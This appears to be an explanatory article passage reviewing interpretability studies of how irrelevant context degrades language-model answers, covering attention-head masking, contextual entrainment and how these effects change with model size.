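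Replacing the top 20 heads' contributions with those from a clean run restored about a quarter of the lost logit in Llama, a fifth in Mistral and up to 93% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same with other heads of similar depth or score restored less, so the intrusion heads do contribute to the loss, though most of the loss in Llama arises elsewhere.

### Masking ten heads

Replacing contributions requires a second run without the distractor, but masking doesn't, because it only stops selected heads from attending to the distractor. Each head's remaining attention is scaled up so that it still sums to 1. If a head gave a fifth of its attention to the distractor, the mask removes that fifth and multiplies the rest by 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

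Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads in each model, leaving out heads that also help it find answers in useful text. They masked the chosen heads and tested the models on two sets of arithmetic problems with distractors (GSM-IC and GSM-DC), on HotpotQA with extra paragraphs, and on PubMedQA, whose questions are about biomedical abstracts. On average, masking these heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking all of the top 20 heads, including those they had left out, recovered only 31%.

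The table gives HotpotQA accuracy in per cent with four or eight irrelevant paragraphs. "Restored" means the researchers replaced the running sum at the last position with the one from a clean run.

| Model | None added | Four added | Four, masked | Eight added | Eight, masked | Eight, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 44 | 44 | 18 | 47 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 40 | 42 | 24 | 58 | 68 |
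| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 | 50 | 46 | 22 | 52 | 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 42 | 32 | 36 | 18 | 38 | 42 |

The gains with eight paragraphs are large, but with four the mask made little difference. Oddly, all four masked models did better with eight irrelevant paragraphs than with four. The unmasked scores are all even percentages, as they would be with 50 questions, so some of this could be chance. The 57% average is also uncertain because it uses 63% for PubMedQA, while the appendix gives 45% for the nine PubMedQA conditions in which distractors lowered accuracy. Using 45% would lower the average to about 52%.

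The mask probably doesn't work by undoing the "Berlin" effect. On the short factual prompts, a ten-head mask raised the right answer's logit in Llama by only about 0.01, after it had fallen by at least 1.45. The extra paragraphs in HotpotQA, unlike a sentence about computers, contain names that could pass for answers, and the mask may help mainly by making the model less likely to choose them. The accuracy results don't include a control that masks ten randomly chosen heads on the same tasks, so they don't show how much the improvement depends on the choice of heads.

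Restoring the clean running sum recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. This is circular as a remedy, since anyone who can run the model without the distractor can use that answer. The result is also little evidence of where the damage starts. In Llama, the replacement came just before the last two layers, when the next token in the clean run was already nearly determined.

To use the mask, someone also has to specify which part of the prompt to block. When a prompt contained both an irrelevant sentence and one stating the answer, blocking both in 20 intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers didn't report how the ten-head mask affects a chat model's accuracy, and only about six of the ten heads selected in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B were the same as in the base version.

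### Copying words from the context

Earlier research also examined the copying that Kukreja and colleagues observed. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call it contextual entrainment, which means that a token becomes more likely once it has appeared in the context, whether or not it is relevant. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on factual prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". Even when they put just one random word before the prompt, such as "Promotion", that word became more likely to come next.

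Entrainment can be strong without changing the answer. Words from the context often became 10 to 100 times as likely, but they started with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In a test on capital cities, an irrelevant city rose from about 1,757th place among the possible next tokens to 38th, while the right answer stayed first.

An irrelevant sentence can also lead to a better answer when a question is ambiguous. Llama 3.1 8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's main language came first, the top continuations shifted to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence evidently made the literal reading more likely, much as the puns before the iPhone joke made a punning reading more likely.

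Niu and colleagues searched for the smallest set of heads whose removal suppressed the copying. For capital cities they found 36 heads, and switching these off dropped the irrelevant city back to about 1,290th place. None of the 36 is among Llama's top 20 intrusion heads. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time, so this result is consistent with the two effects involving different parts of the network.

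Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, which would make a general remedy impractical. Zheng and Shi (2026) disagree in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They searched across 19 kinds of fact at once and found 80 heads, 75 of which also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. Switching off all 80 reversed the harm by a factor of 1.46, where 1 would be full recovery. This overshoot may be a warning sign, because a similar intervention in Hong and colleagues' medical tests made models avoid whatever answer the added sentence suggested.

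Chat training seems to reduce the harm considerably. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a true but irrelevant statement such as "Paris is part of France" before questions like "Which country is Tokyo in?" The base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost 13 to 49 points of accuracy. The chat versions of Gemma and Llama lost 6 or 7 points, and Mistral's lost none. Results from base models, including those in *The Intrusion Pathway*, may therefore overstate the effect on chatbots.

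Liu and Chu also switched off 2–4% of the heads, chosen because they contributed to copying for many kinds of fact. This roughly halved the entrainment, but average accuracy with the irrelevant statement rose only from 60.7% to 64.5%. Accuracy without the statement was 77.5%.

### Larger models copy different things

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how entrainment changes with model size in the Cerebras-GPT family, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the change in logit for the misleading word in the context and for the right answer.

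| Text before the question | Misleading word, 111M | Misleading word, 13B | Right answer, 111M | Right answer, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to the question | +9.69 | +2.30 | +3.20 | +1.23 |
| True fact of the same kind | +7.06 | +3.90 | +1.35 | +3.34 |
| Unrelated fact | +3.02 | +4.61 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| Random word | +0.82 | +1.97 | +0.10 | −0.21 |

Larger models were much less inclined to repeat a false answer but more inclined to repeat an unrelated word. The changes roughly follow a power law,

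E ∝ N^b,

where E is the rise in the misleading word's logit, N is the number of parameters, and b is −0.33 for false answers and +0.22 for random words. A model ten times as large would therefore have 10^−0.33 ≈ 0.47 times the rise for a false answer and 10^0.22 ≈ 1.7 times the rise for a random word. The Pythia models showed the same pattern.

After an unrelated fact, the right answer in the 13B model still led the copied word by about 6 logits, or odds of nearly 400 to 1, so the researchers' conclusion that larger models are worse at ignoring noise overstates the practical effect. The trends also may not hold for every model or measure. When Liu and Chu measured whole sentences in newer models of up to 72 billion parameters, entrainment from true statements fell with size, while entrainment from false ones rose slightly.

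An unrelated fact hardly changed the right answer's logit in any Cerebras-GPT model and raised it slightly in Pythia 6.9B. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, short irrelevant sentences lowered that logit by about 0.5 in the same Pythia model. The choice of sentences may explain the difference, but the conflicting results make the weakening of the right answer less well established than the copying.

### What copying leaves unexplained

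Entrainment would help explain why a medical distractor pulls models towards the answer it mentions. But those models chose option letters, so a copied disease name would have to affect the choice indirectly. Neither entrainment nor a general weakening of the right answer explains why the pseudo-words in Zhang and colleagues' study improved some answers and made others worse.

Kukreja and colleagues traced the pathway only in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on short factual prompts and name-tracking sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Restoring the clean state also recovered the lost accuracy in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that the same heads or steps are involved. A direct test would be to look for intrusion heads in gpt-oss-120b, one of the open models in the pseudo-word study, using the questions whose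 answers changed.
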